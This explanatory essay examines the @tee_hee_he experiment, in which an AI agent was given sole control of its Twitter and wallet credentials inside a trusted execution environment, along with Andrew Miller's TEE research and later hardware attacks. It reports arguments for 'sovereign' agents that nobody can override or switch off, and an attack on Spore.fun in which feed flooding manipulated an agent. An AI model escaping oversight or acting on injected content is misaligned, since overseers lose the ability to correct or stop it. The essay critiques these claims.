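# AI agents that hold their own keys: Andrew Miller, Flashbots and the @tee_hee_he experiment

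## Keys, secure hardware and Andrew Miller's path to AI agents

@tee_hee_he is an AI agent: a program that prompts a language model for its next action and carries it out through online accounts. Six people released it on 29 October 2024 with a Twitter (now X) account and a wallet on Ethereum, a public ledger that thousands of computers keep jointly. The six came from Nous Research, a company that builds openly available language models, and Teleport, a project of the blockchain research company Flashbots. They claimed that for its first week only the program could use the account or the wallet, and that strangers could verify this themselves.

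The launch post on the Nous Research website lists one of the six as socrates1024, the handle of Andrew Miller, a computer security researcher at the University of Illinois. The method he and his colleagues used came out of research on the more ordinary problem of letting someone use an account without handing it over.

### Passwords, private keys and sealed processors

Suppose Anna will be on a flight during a football final and wants her friend Ben to post one message from her Twitter account if their team wins. If she tells him her password, he can also read her private messages, or change the password and lock her out. Twitter has a more limited option called an access token, a string of characters that lets an app act on an account without the password. But a token that can post can also delete posts and unfollow people. Sun, MacArthur and colleagues, including Miller, call this "over-authorizing"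 in their post *TEE-enabled Social Games*. They worry that an app owner might keep the tokens and use them "for just one more purpose", or lose them to thieves.

A blockchain wallet gives Anna even less recourse. Her private key is a secret number that produces the digital signatures authorising payments, and the network accepts any payment with a valid signature. Websites can reset a password, but *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) points out that on a blockchain the key alone controls the assets. If Ben sees the key once, Anna's only remedy is to move her money to a new address before he takes it.

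One way around this is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor where the machine's operator is meant to be unable to read or alter what runs. Intel makes two kinds: SGX, which shields part of an application, and TDX, which shields a whole virtual machine. Anna could give her token to a program that runs inside a TEE and posts one message for Ben and nothing more. Neither Ben nor the server's owner would see the token.

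Anna still has to check that the distant machine runs that program, and not one that copies her token. Remote attestation supplies the evidence. The hardware computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs a statement containing it. The signature traces back to the chip maker's key. The statement also covers the hardware's configuration and has a field that the program fills in, often with a public key that others can use to send it encrypted messages. Anna, or an expert she trusts, computes the hash of the published code and compares it with the one in the statement. If they match, she sends the token. Attestation only identifies the program, so somebody still has to read the code and judge whether it does what its makers promise.

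### Why Miller came round to trusted hardware

Miller moved from augmented reality to Bitcoin as a graduate student, and the publications listed on the University of Illinois' *Andrew Miller* page range from blockchain consensus to private computation. According to the podcast notes to Into the Bytecode's *Andrew Miller on TEEs, account delegation, research, and the early days*, he works on product at Teleport, sits on the board of the Zcash Foundation, which supports a privacy-focused cryptocurrency, and is associate director of IC3, an academic blockchain research initiative. He also works with Flashbots, a company best known for its research on the profits people can make by controlling the order of blockchain transactions, for instance by buying just ahead of a large order that will push up the price. Preventing this requires hiding pending trades for a few seconds, which is largely why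 Flashbots took up TEEs.

Miller at first opposed trusted hardware. In *TEEs with Andrew Miller*, a Zero Knowledge podcast interview from 11 September 2024, he recalled thinking it was "bad for users and bad for freedom". He had been a free-software enthusiast, and people in that camp associated such chips with copy protection, which makes a computer enforce a film studio's rules against its owner.

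So he looked to mathematics instead. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone who knows a secret prove a fact about it without revealing the secret. Miller co-wrote Hawk, a 2016 system that combined such proofs with smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that hold and move assets by fixed rules. He was also one of six participants in the ceremony that generated Zcash's public starting parameters. Each participant used secret random numbers that nobody was to recover afterwards. During the day-long ceremony, Miller slept on a mattress beside his computer, and he then broke the computer with a sledgehammer.

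Whoever makes a zero-knowledge proof must know the secret, so these proofs alone are not enough to run an auction in which nobody, including the auctioneer, sees the losing bids. Multiparty computation makes such an auction possible. Each bidder splits a bid into shares and sends them to several machines, so that no single machine can read the bid. The machines then compute on the shares together and reveal only the winner.

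Miller worked on one such system, Ratel, for nearly three years. It was slow and hard to program, and the team kept to simplified examples. He told Zero Knowledge that he would have continued if speed had been the only problem, but the risk of collusion stopped him. If the people running the machines combine their shares, they can decrypt every bid without leaving a trace, and even honest operators cannot prove that they haven't done so. Faster software does not address this, but a TEE helps because operators who cannot extract their shares cannot combine them. Miller concluded that multiparty computation needs TEEs even when it works well, and his long-term ideal is to use both together.

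He also argued, more generally, that even the most advanced cryptography anyone hopes for could not supply an irreversible write, meaning a change of state that nobody can undo. Anna's one-post permission shows why. Even if cryptographers could scramble the posting program so thoroughly that Ben could run it on his laptop but never extract the token, he could copy the program before using it, post his message with one copy, and post again with the other. The second copy would have no record that the first had run. *DelegaTEE* (Matetic, Schneider and colleagues, 2018), which Miller co-wrote, had already noted that perfect scrambling of arbitrary programs is provably impossible, and that weaker forms would let a user replay the program unless each use somehow changed or revoked the credential.

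Something outside the mathematics has to record how often a secret has been used. Miller allowed that it need not be trusted hardware, but said he could think of nothing else that fits. This seems to undersell blockchains, which are designed to keep a record that is very hard to rewind. A TEE on its own is weaker than a blockchain on this point, because its operator may be able to restart it from an old saved state. In practice Miller relies on both. He described a standard design in which the program in the TEE follows a blockchain and acts only on instructions from it, so the chip protects the secret while the blockchain tracks how often it has been used.

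### What he concedes

Miller concedes several of the sceptics' points. He said in the interview that Intel could build in a back door, or sign a false attestation for a program that protects nothing. An attacker with a laboratory and the chip in hand might extract secrets by lowering its voltage. Programmers also have to guard against side channels, such as patterns of memory use that reveal what a program is doing. Miller replies that in the cloud, Intel designs the chip but a company such as Microsoft runs the server, so exploiting a back door would take the help of both. He adds that Flashbots needs secrecy for about twenty seconds per trade, and he doubts that a large company would expose such a capability, and embarrass itself before its business customers, to skim trading profits.

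That reasoning suits short-lived trades better than it suits a wallet. Miller, posting as socrates1024, wrote in *Debunking TEE FUD*, a forum post with a colleague, that "TEEs WILL be broken again, but they're useful anyway." The two advised choosing uses in which a break is not a disaster, and contrasted protecting trades with storing funds. An agent that owns a wallet stores funds for as long as it runs.

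Others close to the work were no more optimistic. Flashbots researchers wrote in *Zero Trust Execution Environments*, an essay published in the month of the launch, that TEEs on the market "simply do not offer sufficient security guarantees". An engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs, had argued since 2024 that attestation in the cloud often replaces direct evidence from the chip with trust in the cloud company's own opaque checking service. He returned to the subject in 2026 in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Where he is right, Miller's two independent companies are closer to being one, because the company that runs the machine also vouches for it.

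### From lending an account to giving it up

DelegaTEE was designed for people to share their accounts with other people. In one version, Ben starts the program in a TEE on his own computer. Anna connects to it, checks the attestation, and sends her password and a list of rules. The program logs in to the website and passes on the requests that the rules permit Ben to make, until his permission expires. Matetic and colleagues built this for email, PayPal, bank and credit card payments, and websites in general, and ran it with real accounts on commercial services including Gmail and PayPal. The services did not have to cooperate or be told. One use the researchers foresaw was a market in which people sell advertisers the right to post in their name, with limits on how much and on what subject.

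Six years later Teleport built something close to that. A user authorises the app, the access token goes into a TEE, and she gets a link that lets one person post once from her account. She can attach a condition in plain English, which a language model checks before anything is posted. Teleport's page gives the examples of allowing only good-natured posts about cute cats, or allowing a post only if Germany beats Spain at Euro 2024. The link is also a tradable blockchain token, so its holder can auction it or give it away. A smart contract counts the uses, which is how the team ran into the problem of the irreversible write. The makers called the project "a provocative stunt" and warned that nobody had audited it, but they also called it a first step towards AI agents that deal with one another through ordinary web accounts.

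The owner of a Teleport link keeps her password and can still log in, delete Ben's message or cancel the token. Sun and colleagues therefore call this partial encumbrance. Encumbrance means placing an account's credentials inside a TEE so that they can be used only under the rules of the program there. Full encumbrance applies those rules to the owner as well. Miller sketched the procedure in the September interview. The owner goes through the website's forgotten-password process, and the program in the TEE receives the new password. After that, she can access the account only through the program.

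Austgen and colleagues define the idea precisely for private keys. They describe the rules as a function Γ(P, m, st), which equals 1 if participant P may obtain a signature on message m when the system is in state st, and 0 if not. The state includes a log of past signatures and the current contents of the blockchain. Another function, β, determines which changes to Γ are allowed. In an ordinary wallet, Γ equals 1 for the owner whatever the message. For a single-use permission, Γ equals 1 for Ben until the log contains an entry from him, and 0 afterwards. The same notation can describe an agent with sole control of its wallet. Γ then equals 1 only for requests from the agent's own program, and β equals 0 for every proposed change. @tee_hee_he was an attempt to give an agent this kind of control over both a wallet and a Twitter account.

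### Liquefaction and vote buying

Miller told Zero Knowledge that this kind of delegation is controversial because it changes the access rules beyond what the account provider offers. Sometimes the provider has good reasons for those rules. Many blockchain projects give out things that recipients aren't supposed to sell, such as voting rights or tokens that serve as personal identity documents. They attach these to an address and assume that one person controls it. In liquefaction, the owner breaks that assumption by keeping the address's key in a TEE and renting or selling the use of the key without moving the asset.

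For example, this makes vote buying enforceable. Ordinarily, a voter could take a buyer's money and still vote as she liked. She can't do that if her key sits in a TEE whose program lets only the buyer sign ballots until the poll closes. The arrangement leaves no direct trace on the blockchain, so outsiders see nothing unusual. Austgen and colleagues built a working version for organisations whose members vote by blockchain. They argue that whether a use of the technique counts as an attack is subjective, and they point to benign uses, such as letting a group pool money for an auction without revealing its budget to rival bidders.

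They also recommend a defence called complete knowledge, a proof that one party knows the key outright and can use it without restriction. A voting system that required this proof to keep out bought votes would presumably also reject an agent whose key no person has ever seen, which would be awkward for projects like @tee_hee_he.

### "Autonomous" and "sovereign"

The makers of @tee_hee_he called it "fully autonomous". Their launch post does not use the word "sovereign", which is now often applied to such agents. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, report that blockchain communities increasingly speak of "self-sovereign" or "sovereign agents". Their source is a general survey of agents based on language models, which is weak evidence of how people talk, but the term is in use. EigenCloud's *From wallet to company* applies it to Sovra, an AI cartoonist that the blockchain company built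 to run in a TEE, keep its own secrets and reinvest its earnings.

Scholars have since defined self-sovereignty in different ways. In *Trustless Autonomy* (2025), it means that an agent, once launched, holds its own private keys and makes its own decisions. Hu and Rong also require that no single party can override or end the agent. They treat this as a matter of degree that depends on how well the underlying machines and networks resist interference. @tee_hee_he held its own keys, but it ran on a single computer that its makers could switch off.

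## How @tee_hee_he was given sole control of its accounts

### The hidden operator

Popular AI accounts depended on people. The operators of @truth_terminal, for example, pasted the model's output into Twitter by hand. Followers could not tell whether they did so faithfully, because anyone with the password could also write their own posts or delete the model's. The launch post on the Nous Research website calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside.

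People who have seen a password cannot prove they have forgotten it, so the makers of @tee_hee_he wanted to hand over its accounts without ever learning the final password. Nous Research and Teleport's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024), the readme file that accompanies the code, lists three requirements. The agent must have sole access to its accounts (exclusive control), outsiders must be able to check that no human intervenes (verifiable independence), and the makers must have no technical way to take back control (irrevocable delegation). @tee_hee_he did not meet the third requirement, because its makers programmed it to return the credentials after seven days.

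### Handing over the wallet and the Twitter account

Giving @tee_hee_he sole control of its wallet was the easy part, because only the private key controls a wallet. The program generated that key inside the TEE and never sent it to an outside service, so no one else could access the wallet.

There are several ways into a Twitter account. Someone can log in with the password, reset it through the linked email address or phone number, or keep using an app or browser session they authorised earlier. A person also has to open the account, so somebody knows the first password. The makers needed the program in the TEE to close all of these routes.

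@tee_hee_he also needed sole control of the email account linked to its Twitter account, because whoever controls that address can reset the Twitter password. The email account could have a recovery address of its own, which would create the same problem. Running a mail server inside the TEE would have solved this, but the team chose Cock.li, an email service that lets people open an account without a recovery address. Cock.li's operators presumably still had the technical means to open the mailbox, a possibility the launch post does not discuss.

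The makers gave the program the email password. Using a browser inside the TEE, the program confirmed that the email account had no recovery options and replaced the password with one it generated. It then logged in to Twitter, changed that password too, linked the Twitter account to the secured email address, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions. The program had to secure the email account first because the makers could otherwise have used it to reset the new Twitter password. Finally, the program obtained an access token for reading, posting and sending direct messages, partly because Twitter's systems are less likely to flag a token than an automated browser. From then on, it tweeted every thirty minutes.

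The launch post mentions a simpler alternative, in which the agent would sign each tweet with its private key and followers would disregard any tweet without a valid signature. This would not require control over the Twitter account, but the makers could still have deleted the agent's tweets or posted unsigned ones under its name.

### What a sceptical follower can check

A follower who suspects that one of the six makers is writing @tee_hee_he's tweets can look at the agent's attestation, which the team published. The program generated it immediately after resetting the account password. An earlier attestation would have shown only that the right program was running while the makers still knew the password.

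Clara first checks the signature. If it traces back to Intel, a key that Intel certified signed the statement, and nobody has altered the statement since. The signature doesn't show where the machine is or whether somebody has extracted the signing key from a chip. Clara then checks the hardware configuration. If it matches, the machine's firmware was a version with no known security flaws at the time, though it may have had undiscovered ones.

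The hashes that identify the software take the most work to check. The agent ran on dstack, a framework for running ordinary applications inside a TDX virtual machine. Phala, the company behind dstack, published a guide to checking this attestation. Some of the hashes cover the operating system, and another covers a configuration file that names the application to load. Clara can start the published operating system on her own TDX machine and compare its hashes with the agent's. If they match, she knows that the agent's machine started the same system. That system has no remote login, and an administrator can do nothing to it except stop it. She can then download the application by its hash and inspect it.

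According to the launch post, anybody can download the code from GitHub and reproduce the measurement. But Phala said that building the operating system from its source code did not reliably produce an identical file at the time, and it hoped developers would make their application files reproducible in future. Clara can therefore confirm which finished program was running, but not that the team built it from the source code she has read. To check that, she would have to reverse-engineer the finished program. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a walkthrough on the Flashbots forum, describes the same gap as a core challenge for attestation generally.

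The team could not publish the configuration file because it also contained API keys, the passwords that a program uses with outside services. Phala worked around this with a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden file has the hash recorded in the attestation and that one line of it names the published application. The proof reveals nothing about the other lines, which Phala says can include start-up arguments and settings. These could change what the program does, depending on how it reads them, and Clara has to take them on trust.

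Phala assigns three measurement registers to the core of the operating system, but two of them contain only zeros in the decoded attestation, and Phala does not explain why. The reason may be harmless, perhaps that this version recorded everything in the first register, but a careful auditor would ask Phala about the zeros.

The program fills in the remaining field with the Twitter username. Because the published code writes the username only after changing the passwords, Clara can conclude from a match that the program completed the handover for this account. This holds only if she has checked the code, since a fraudulent program could write any username without changing a password. She also relies on Twitter having closed the old sessions when the program asked it to.

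Nous Research does not mention the wallet address as part of this field. ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* (2024) reports that the account's first tweet announced the address, so Clara would get it from there. Her confidence in the wallet therefore depends on her confidence in the account.

Few followers will do all this themselves. *Evidence bundle*, a page on Miller's website about a different TEE application, automates the comparison between the running code and the public code. It suggests that visitors who don't want to read the code forward the link to someone who reviews code professionally.

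According to Phala's timeline, the team announced the agent at 4:11 p.m. Pacific time and released the code at 7:19 p.m., so even an expert would have had to wait about three hours to inspect it. The Nous Research post still has "TODO" in place of some links to the evidence.

### How autonomous was it?

If every check passes and Clara is satisfied with the hidden settings, she has good evidence that only a program held the password, but she still doesn't know whether a language model wrote the tweets.

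The model ran outside the TEE. The program sent its prompts to OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to language models, and the makers wrote that they were "explicitly relying on trusting OpenRouter" to run them faithfully. Someone at OpenRouter, or at the company hosting the model, could have typed the replies. This is far-fetched, but followers had the same suspicion about @truth_terminal. The design shifted the opportunity to impersonate the model from the six makers, who had an obvious motive, to companies with hardly any. That is an improvement, but it falls short of the launch post's standard that every component, including the model, must be tamper-proof.

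People also wrote the program and set it to run every half hour, as its makers acknowledge. They use "autonomy" to mean that nobody controls the system once it is set up, regardless of where the agent's aims come from.

Several parties could have stopped @tee_hee_he. The makers could "simply pull the power plug" on the one machine that ran it, as they put it, and Twitter could have suspended the account. The API keys also came from outside the TEE, so whoever held the accounts behind them could presumably have cancelled them, which would have left @tee_hee_he with its passwords but nothing to post. Twitter had no power over its wallet, but switching off the machine for good would have stranded any money in it unless the program had stored a recoverable copy of the private key.

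Seven days after launch, the program was to print the account credentials to a log so that the makers could recover the account or move it to a new AI owner. The launch post does not specify whether these credentials included the wallet's key.

This was a sensible precaution with an untested program, and the makers announced it in advance. But it means the attestation covers only the first seven days. From the eighth day, Clara is in the same position as a follower of @truth_terminal, unless a new program takes over the account in a fresh handover and publishes its own attestation.

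The team published the launch post on Medium and the Nous Research website, and the Nous Research version states the claim more softly. It presents the project as "a social experiment" with "secure guardrails", intended to make it "difficult" for developers to access or modify the AI after launch. "Difficult" seems accurate. But the same version also includes the line "we truly cannot tamper with or modify this AI", in the sentence that mentions the power plug. The readme goes further by requiring the transfer of control to be "technically irreversible", yet it lists the seven-day release among the security features.

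### The $TEE token and the end of the week

At 4:45 on launch day, thirty-four minutes after the announcement, somebody created $TEE, a memecoin, which is a cryptocurrency token that people buy for the joke or in the hope that others will pay more. ChainCatcher reported on 31 October that the token's total market value had approached $50 million within six hours and had since fallen to $20 million. The first buyers could not have checked the agent's code, because the team had not yet released it.

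The agent's Twitter profile and the launch post both disclaimed any connection with a token. ChainCatcher reports that a Twitter user was suspicious because the first address to send money to the agent's wallet had also bought $TEE very early and kept most of it. Other traders noticed this and rushed to buy the token. The link is weak evidence against the makers, since the agent had just tweeted its wallet address and anybody could send money there.

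Phala errs the other way in claiming that the attestation makes it easy to verify that the agent and the token are not linked. An attestation can support the claim that the agent's program did not issue $TEE, but it does not show what the six makers, or people they knew, did with their own wallets.

The credentials were due for release on 5 November 2024. The team was still changing the public code on 7 November, according to the listing that carries the readme. It is unclear whether the makers later took the account back, passed it to another program or left @tee_hee_he running.

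### Hardware attacks and Flashbots' reply

Phala's guide says that even hackers with physical access to the hardware cannot tamper with the agent. Within a year, academic researchers showed otherwise, publishing three physical attacks on server TEEs in autumn 2025: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice dated 28 October, explains that the first two concerned an older generation of its server processors and that the third extended the work to newer ones.

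Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe in *TEE.fail* an attack that costs under $1,000 and is within reach of hobbyists. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to a server. The researchers extracted attestation keys from machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully trusted and up to date. An attacker with such a key can sign a valid attestation for a program that runs with no protection. The researchers conclude that this breaks TDX's guarantees for every application that relies on dstack. They also took a secret key directly out of a running TEE belonging to Secret, a blockchain for private contracts, and used it to obtain the network's master key.

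The person with the server could run the agent unprotected, read its passwords, and produce an attestation that still matches in every field Clara checked. Or they could wait until the agent's wallet holds enough to be worth stealing, then extract the private key. The launch post doesn't name a data centre, but Phala refers to "our server", which suggests that Phala hosted the machine. Clara may therefore have been relying on the honesty of the company that wrote the guide.

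Chuang and colleagues do not report any attack on @tee_hee_he, whose guaranteed week had ended long before. The danger is greater for agents meant to hold money for years, a kind of use Miller had already advised against.

Intel considers physical attacks of this kind outside what its TEEs are meant to withstand. According to Chuang and colleagues, it has also indicated that an update cannot fix the weakness in existing processors.

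Flashbots made a similar argument in its first reply, in autumn 2025. The researchers had used BuilderNet, Flashbots' TEE-based network for assembling Ethereum blocks, as one of their examples. Flashbots said they had attacked a laboratory copy, while the real network admits only approved operators in vetted cloud data centres, where an attacker cannot get at the hardware. It conceded that opening the network to anyone would need stronger guarantees.

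Quintus, a Flashbots researcher, made a more hopeful argument in *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, in which he thanks Miller among others. SGX once had stronger memory protection, but Intel removed it because it slowed the machine down. Quintus argues that the attacks reflect what customers have been willing to pay for, not a limit on what secure hardware can do. He may be right, but an agent launched today has to run on existing chips.

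Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* gave the fuller answer in May 2026. It accepts that attestation certifies what code is running but not where, so a server in a basement can produce the same attestation as one in a guarded data centre. It proposes adding "proof of cloud", a signed statement from the data centre's owner that the machine is one of theirs.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, 2025) describes one version, which was tested on Google Cloud. It ties the TEE's attestation to a separate security chip in the same server, and the cloud company vouches for that chip. This prevents an attacker from combining evidence from a genuine data centre with an attestation from a machine at home. Intel has proposed a simpler scheme in which the cloud company keeps an inventory of its processors and signs a certificate for each machine. Flashbots thinks this is enough for most users, although it does not cover the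 software that the host runs around the TEE. Flashbots did not know when the scheme would be introduced.

Either way, the evidence depends on the cloud company's conduct and record-keeping. Flashbots points out that under Intel's scheme a stolen server could keep passing the test until the company revoked its certificate, and that a dishonest company could give certified machines to an attacker. It says proof of cloud makes an existing trust relationship explicit but doesn't remove it. For an agent like @tee_hee_he, Clara would have to trust the cloud company as well as Intel, OpenRouter and Twitter, and the cloud company could also switch the machine off.

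## Why supporters want AI agents to own things

The language model @truth_terminal had a famous Twitter account without sole control of anything. The makers of @tee_hee_he gave several reasons for letting a model have such control, some half-jokingly, and companies that sell secure computing have added others. Most of these reasons justify giving an agent something less than ownership of property.

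### Proof that no person is posing as the AI

In its post, Nous Research describes the problem as a "human deepfaking an AI" and compares the usual AI account to a tightrope act with safety ropes, when the audience wants "the real deal". Buyers of GOAT, a token associated with @truth_terminal, also had a financial interest in knowing whether a machine or its creator wrote the account's posts.

This is a good reason for attestation but a weak one for ownership. Signatures would be enough to show which words the agent wrote. The agent would need sole control of the account to keep its makers from deleting the tweets, but it wouldn't need money.

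### Keeping developers away from the money

Crypto traders call it a rug pull when developers attract money to a project and then disappear with it. Phala's *truth of AI Agent* argues that the owner of an ordinary server can do this to an agent by taking its private key, whereas a TEE makes the agent "unruggable". Oasis' *The Agentic Web* warns that without a TEE, users are "effectively at the creator's mercy". Both companies promote their own TEE services.

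People who build these agents give the same reason. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Botao Amber Hu, Yuhan Liu and Helena Rong interviewed eight people for 60 to 90 minutes each. Most were developers or founders at blockchain companies, and one was an academic. The researchers also transcribed eight talks and panels from the Agentic Ethereum 2025 summit, then sorted all the material into themes.

The researchers identified trust as the main motive. One interviewee said that AIs would not trick people as humans do. Another said that because agents hold the private keys, nobody will dump the tokens on the market. A third, a developer at a decentralised cloud provider, said that people who deposit money with an agent need proof that nobody can hijack it. Some interviewees distrusted any system that concentrates power. The researchers recruited known developers and then people those developers recommended,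 so the study shows what motivates enthusiasts but not how common these views are.

Suppose a developer launches an agent that holds 60% of a token's supply, while she keeps another 10% in her own wallet. The TEE stops her from selling the agent's share, but she can still sell her own. She could also have written the program to pay her, which buyers would discover only by reading the code. The hope that AIs will not trick people is hard to reconcile with the paper's own warning that language models can deceive.

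Even where the protection works, the agent only needs to be a custodian. Depositors want their money kept safe from the developer, but they presumably still regard it as theirs and would want it back if the agent malfunctioned. A rule that returns their deposits would serve them better than giving the agent unlimited control.

### Is sole use of a private key ownership?

The makers' boldest argument is that true property is "what one can independently defend". They compare an agent's memory, model and control program to a body, and its accounts to possessions.

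This definition would make a burglar the owner of stolen goods he keeps in a good safe, and would mean that a toddler who inherits a house doesn't own it. Anyone who extracted the agent's private key from the chip would own its money, and taking it would not be theft. People usually use "ownership" to mean a claim that others recognise and that courts will enforce after the owner has lost control. @tee_hee_he had no such claim, and it relied on Intel's chip and whoever ran the server to defend its accounts.

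The definition fits blockchains better than Twitter. Marginal Revolution's *Robert Sams on the future of crypto (from my email)* (2023) contains a more careful version of the argument. Sams doubts that an AI can have agency unless it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. He thinks governments are unlikely to grant AIs legal personhood, so a person will always have to stand behind them in law. He argues that blockchains offer a different system of ownership, contract and dispute resolution that doesn't require such a person.

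Sams is right that an agent needs no legal standing to send a payment on Ethereum or use a smart contract. But if it pays a company for computing and the company delivers nothing, the agent can't sue. Courts can also still pursue the people involved. One developer quoted in *Trustless Autonomy* said that someone else had launched a coin connected with his team's agent, but because his team kept the agent running, "legally we remain responsible". This is his own reading of the law, but it suggests that builders don't expect an agent's private key to shield them. @tee_hee_he's position is more accurately described as "exclusive control" than "exclusive ownership".

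### Whose decision was it?

Suppose an agent's wallet sends $10,000 to a stranger. If the attestation is sound, none of the agent's makers signed the payment by hand. But the makers may have written a prompt that led to the payment, the company that trained the model may have given it a bias, or the stranger may have talked the agent into paying.

Something like the last case happened at Spore.fun, a platform where AI agents issue tokens and create new agents. According to a developer in *Trustless Autonomy*, attackers who never touched an agent's private key made it believe it owned "Betty's token" by flooding its Twitter feed with mentions of the token.

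The investment firm a16z crypto sets a much higher standard for the agents that people use. Its *Agents are starting to operate real systems* calls for proof of how a model was trained, which prompts govern the agent and what the agent has done, along with assurance that the provider cannot change it after launch. Otherwise, the firm argues, whoever controls the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, still has control. The firm has an interest in selling cryptographic solutions, but the list is reasonable. @tee_hee_he offered no proof of how its model was trained.

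One of the makers, who goes by Ropirito, defines agency without reference to property. In *Agents with Agency*, an AI Rebels podcast interview, he complains that people use "agent" for simple wrappers around ChatGPT. For him, an agent works out what needs doing and does it in the background, on somebody's behalf, without waiting for a request. He distinguishes this from a program that runs on a schedule. By that measure @tee_hee_he was only partly an agent, because the model wrote the tweets but a program scheduled them for every half hour.

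### Agents that may refuse

Near its end, the launch post calls for people to set their pet rocks free "as demanded by the AI themselves". It describes AIs as "genuine subjects capable of making decisions based on their own values", with a right to refuse requests that conflict with their interests. It is unclear how serious this is. The same passage discusses a pet rock called Ralph and offers no evidence that @tee_hee_he had interests. The post has six authors, so the passage is not evidence of Miller's own views.

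Even if AIs did have interests, sole control of accounts might not help them refuse requests, since chatbots already do so without owning anything. Money would matter if an agent paid for its own computing, because nobody could force it to comply by threatening to stop paying. But @tee_hee_he ran on a machine and API keys that belonged to other people.

The TEE could even make refusal harder. It prevented the makers from interfering after launch, but it also locked in the instructions they had already written. If the model had written that it would rather not tweet, the program would presumably have posted that text as a tweet.

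### Using agents to make promises credible

Miller's public appearances have dealt mostly with infrastructure. His Into the Bytecode interview, released in December 2024, has a seven-minute segment on internet agents that run in TEEs, between segments on what TEEs make possible and on dstack. At Agentic Ethereum 2025, he joined a panel on infrastructure for agent applications.

Miller has been more specific about how to decide which agents to trust. ERC-8004 is a standard that lets agents register on Ethereum, advertise what they can do and build a reputation. Devcon's *The Trust Layer in the Agentic Stack* (2026), an archive page for a 2025 panel, reported that over 100 projects were involved. ChainFeeds' *Vitalik 谈 AI Agent*, a Chinese-language account of a discussion with Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, explains that the standard handles both "soft trust", based on past performance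 and audits, and "hard trust", based on cryptographic proof or financial guarantees. Miller warned at the event that reputation systems tend to favour incumbents and break down. He suggested that open-source agents enter a TEE and assess the security of closed-source agents there.

Miller had already helped work out a similar scheme for inventors. An inventor who explains an idea to an investor risks having it stolen, but the investor won't pay for an idea he hasn't seen. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each side send an AI agent into a TEE. The inventor's agent reveals the idea, and the investor's agent evaluates it and makes an offer within a fixed budget. If both accept, the TEE releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise, the TEE deletes the session.

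Say the idea is worth $100 with investment, and the inventor could make $40 from it on her own. Without the TEE, she keeps it to herself, so she gets $40 and the investor gets nothing. With the TEE, their agents split the additional $60 equally, so she gets $70 and the investor gets $30. In general, if she could realise a fraction α₀ of the value on her own, her share of the total is (1 + α₀)/2.

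The agents may also make mistakes. The inventor's agent rejects the deal if the investor's agent offers too little, and the budget cap limits the loss if it offers too much. In one of the paper's calculations, the investor's expected profit falls to zero at an error size of 0.4 without a budget cap and 0.6 with one, where 1 is the value of the best possible idea.

The paper also asks how valuable a secret TEEs can protect. It splits the secret among several providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. Let p be the chance that any one provider's breach is detected, C the penalty each colluder pays if caught, and ω the value of the secret. Stealing doesn't pay as long as

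ω ≤ kC × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is one half, a single provider can safely hold a secret worth up to C, while a scheme that takes three colluders to break can protect one worth up to 21C. This assumes that catching any one colluder exposes them all. But the inequality printed just before the formula uses pᵏ as the chance of detection, which would make larger conspiracies harder to detect, and the formula does not follow from it. The result also depends heavily on p, because the value the scheme can protect approaches zero as p does. Someone who attacks a server in their own basement may leave no trace that others can see. Stephenson and colleagues recommend adding proof of cloud to guard against physical access.

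These agents own nothing. They are meant to let two people keep a bargain, which is almost the opposite of making an agent independent. If the negotiation fails, the TEE deletes the session.

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023), an earlier Flashbots paper that Miller did not co-write, is about promises between agents. It gives the example of two drivers who follow a signal at a junction. Sometimes one driver gets a signal to proceed with caution while the other gets a signal to stop. The first driver gains 6 points by obeying but 7 by speeding, so she is tempted to speed. If she has first committed to lose more than 1 point for disobeying, she has no reason to speed.

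But the drivers also have to trust whoever runs the signal. A driver averages about 4.3 points by following it honestly, but gets 7 by bribing the operator to favour her every time. Sun and colleagues therefore want to replace the single operator with cryptography and smart contracts, though they warn that agents could still supply false information or block one another's messages. Before either paper, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) listed hardware, alongside reputation and contracts, among the ways to make commitments credible.

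Flashbots has continued in this direction. The programme for its July 2026 event on agents listed talks on NDAI, private use of AI models and ways for people to delegate their identity to agents. None of the titles mentioned agents that own themselves.

### Escaping the control of a few companies

Other supporters want agents that no company can censor or switch off, which is the strongest practical argument for giving an agent money. An agent with its own funds could buy computing from any willing supplier and switch to another if cut off. ChainFeeds' *以太坊 Trustless Agent Day 深度复盘* (2025) describes ERC-8004 as an agent's passport and x402, a payment standard, as its bank account. With x402, an agent can pay for each request from its wallet, without an API key or a credit card.

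Phala supplies another part of this system, a cloud that runs programs in TEEs on many operators' machines. ElizaOS, an open-source framework that developers have used to build thousands of agents, supplies the agent software. Spore.fun combines the two. Each of its agents starts by issuing a token on the Solana blockchain, and if the token's total market value falls for two weeks, the server stops running the agent. No one has to approve the shutdown at the time, but it depends on the token's market value rather than on whether the agent is doing harm, so a harmful agent with a popular token would keep running.

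*Trustless Autonomy* overstates what the early agents had achieved. It describes @truth_terminal as independently managing its Twitter account and wallet, but the launch post says that people pasted in its tweets. The paper also reports that the creator, Andy Ayrey, considered moving the AI's assets into a charitable trust with human trustees, which suggests that he controlled those assets. It calls @tee_hee_he the first complete implementation of ElizaOS in a TEE, but ElizaOS appears in neither the launch post nor the software requirements that Ecosyste.ms lists for the project. According to Phala's timeline, the framework's co-founder, Shaw Walters, reposted the idea several hours after the launch.

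The paper's interviewees were more cautious about how independent agents are. One pointed out that the models do not run on a blockchain and that the agents work through centralised platforms. Another said that most agents would stop working if someone cut off their data or API access. Interviewees also worried that an independent agent, which has no body and cannot feel punishment, might set itself harmful goals, and that it would be hard to prove that anyone had shut it down for good. One wanted human counsellors with the power to veto risky actions. At the discussion with Buterin, Walters said that usable agents did not exist yet, because models had read how to bake a cake but had never baked one.

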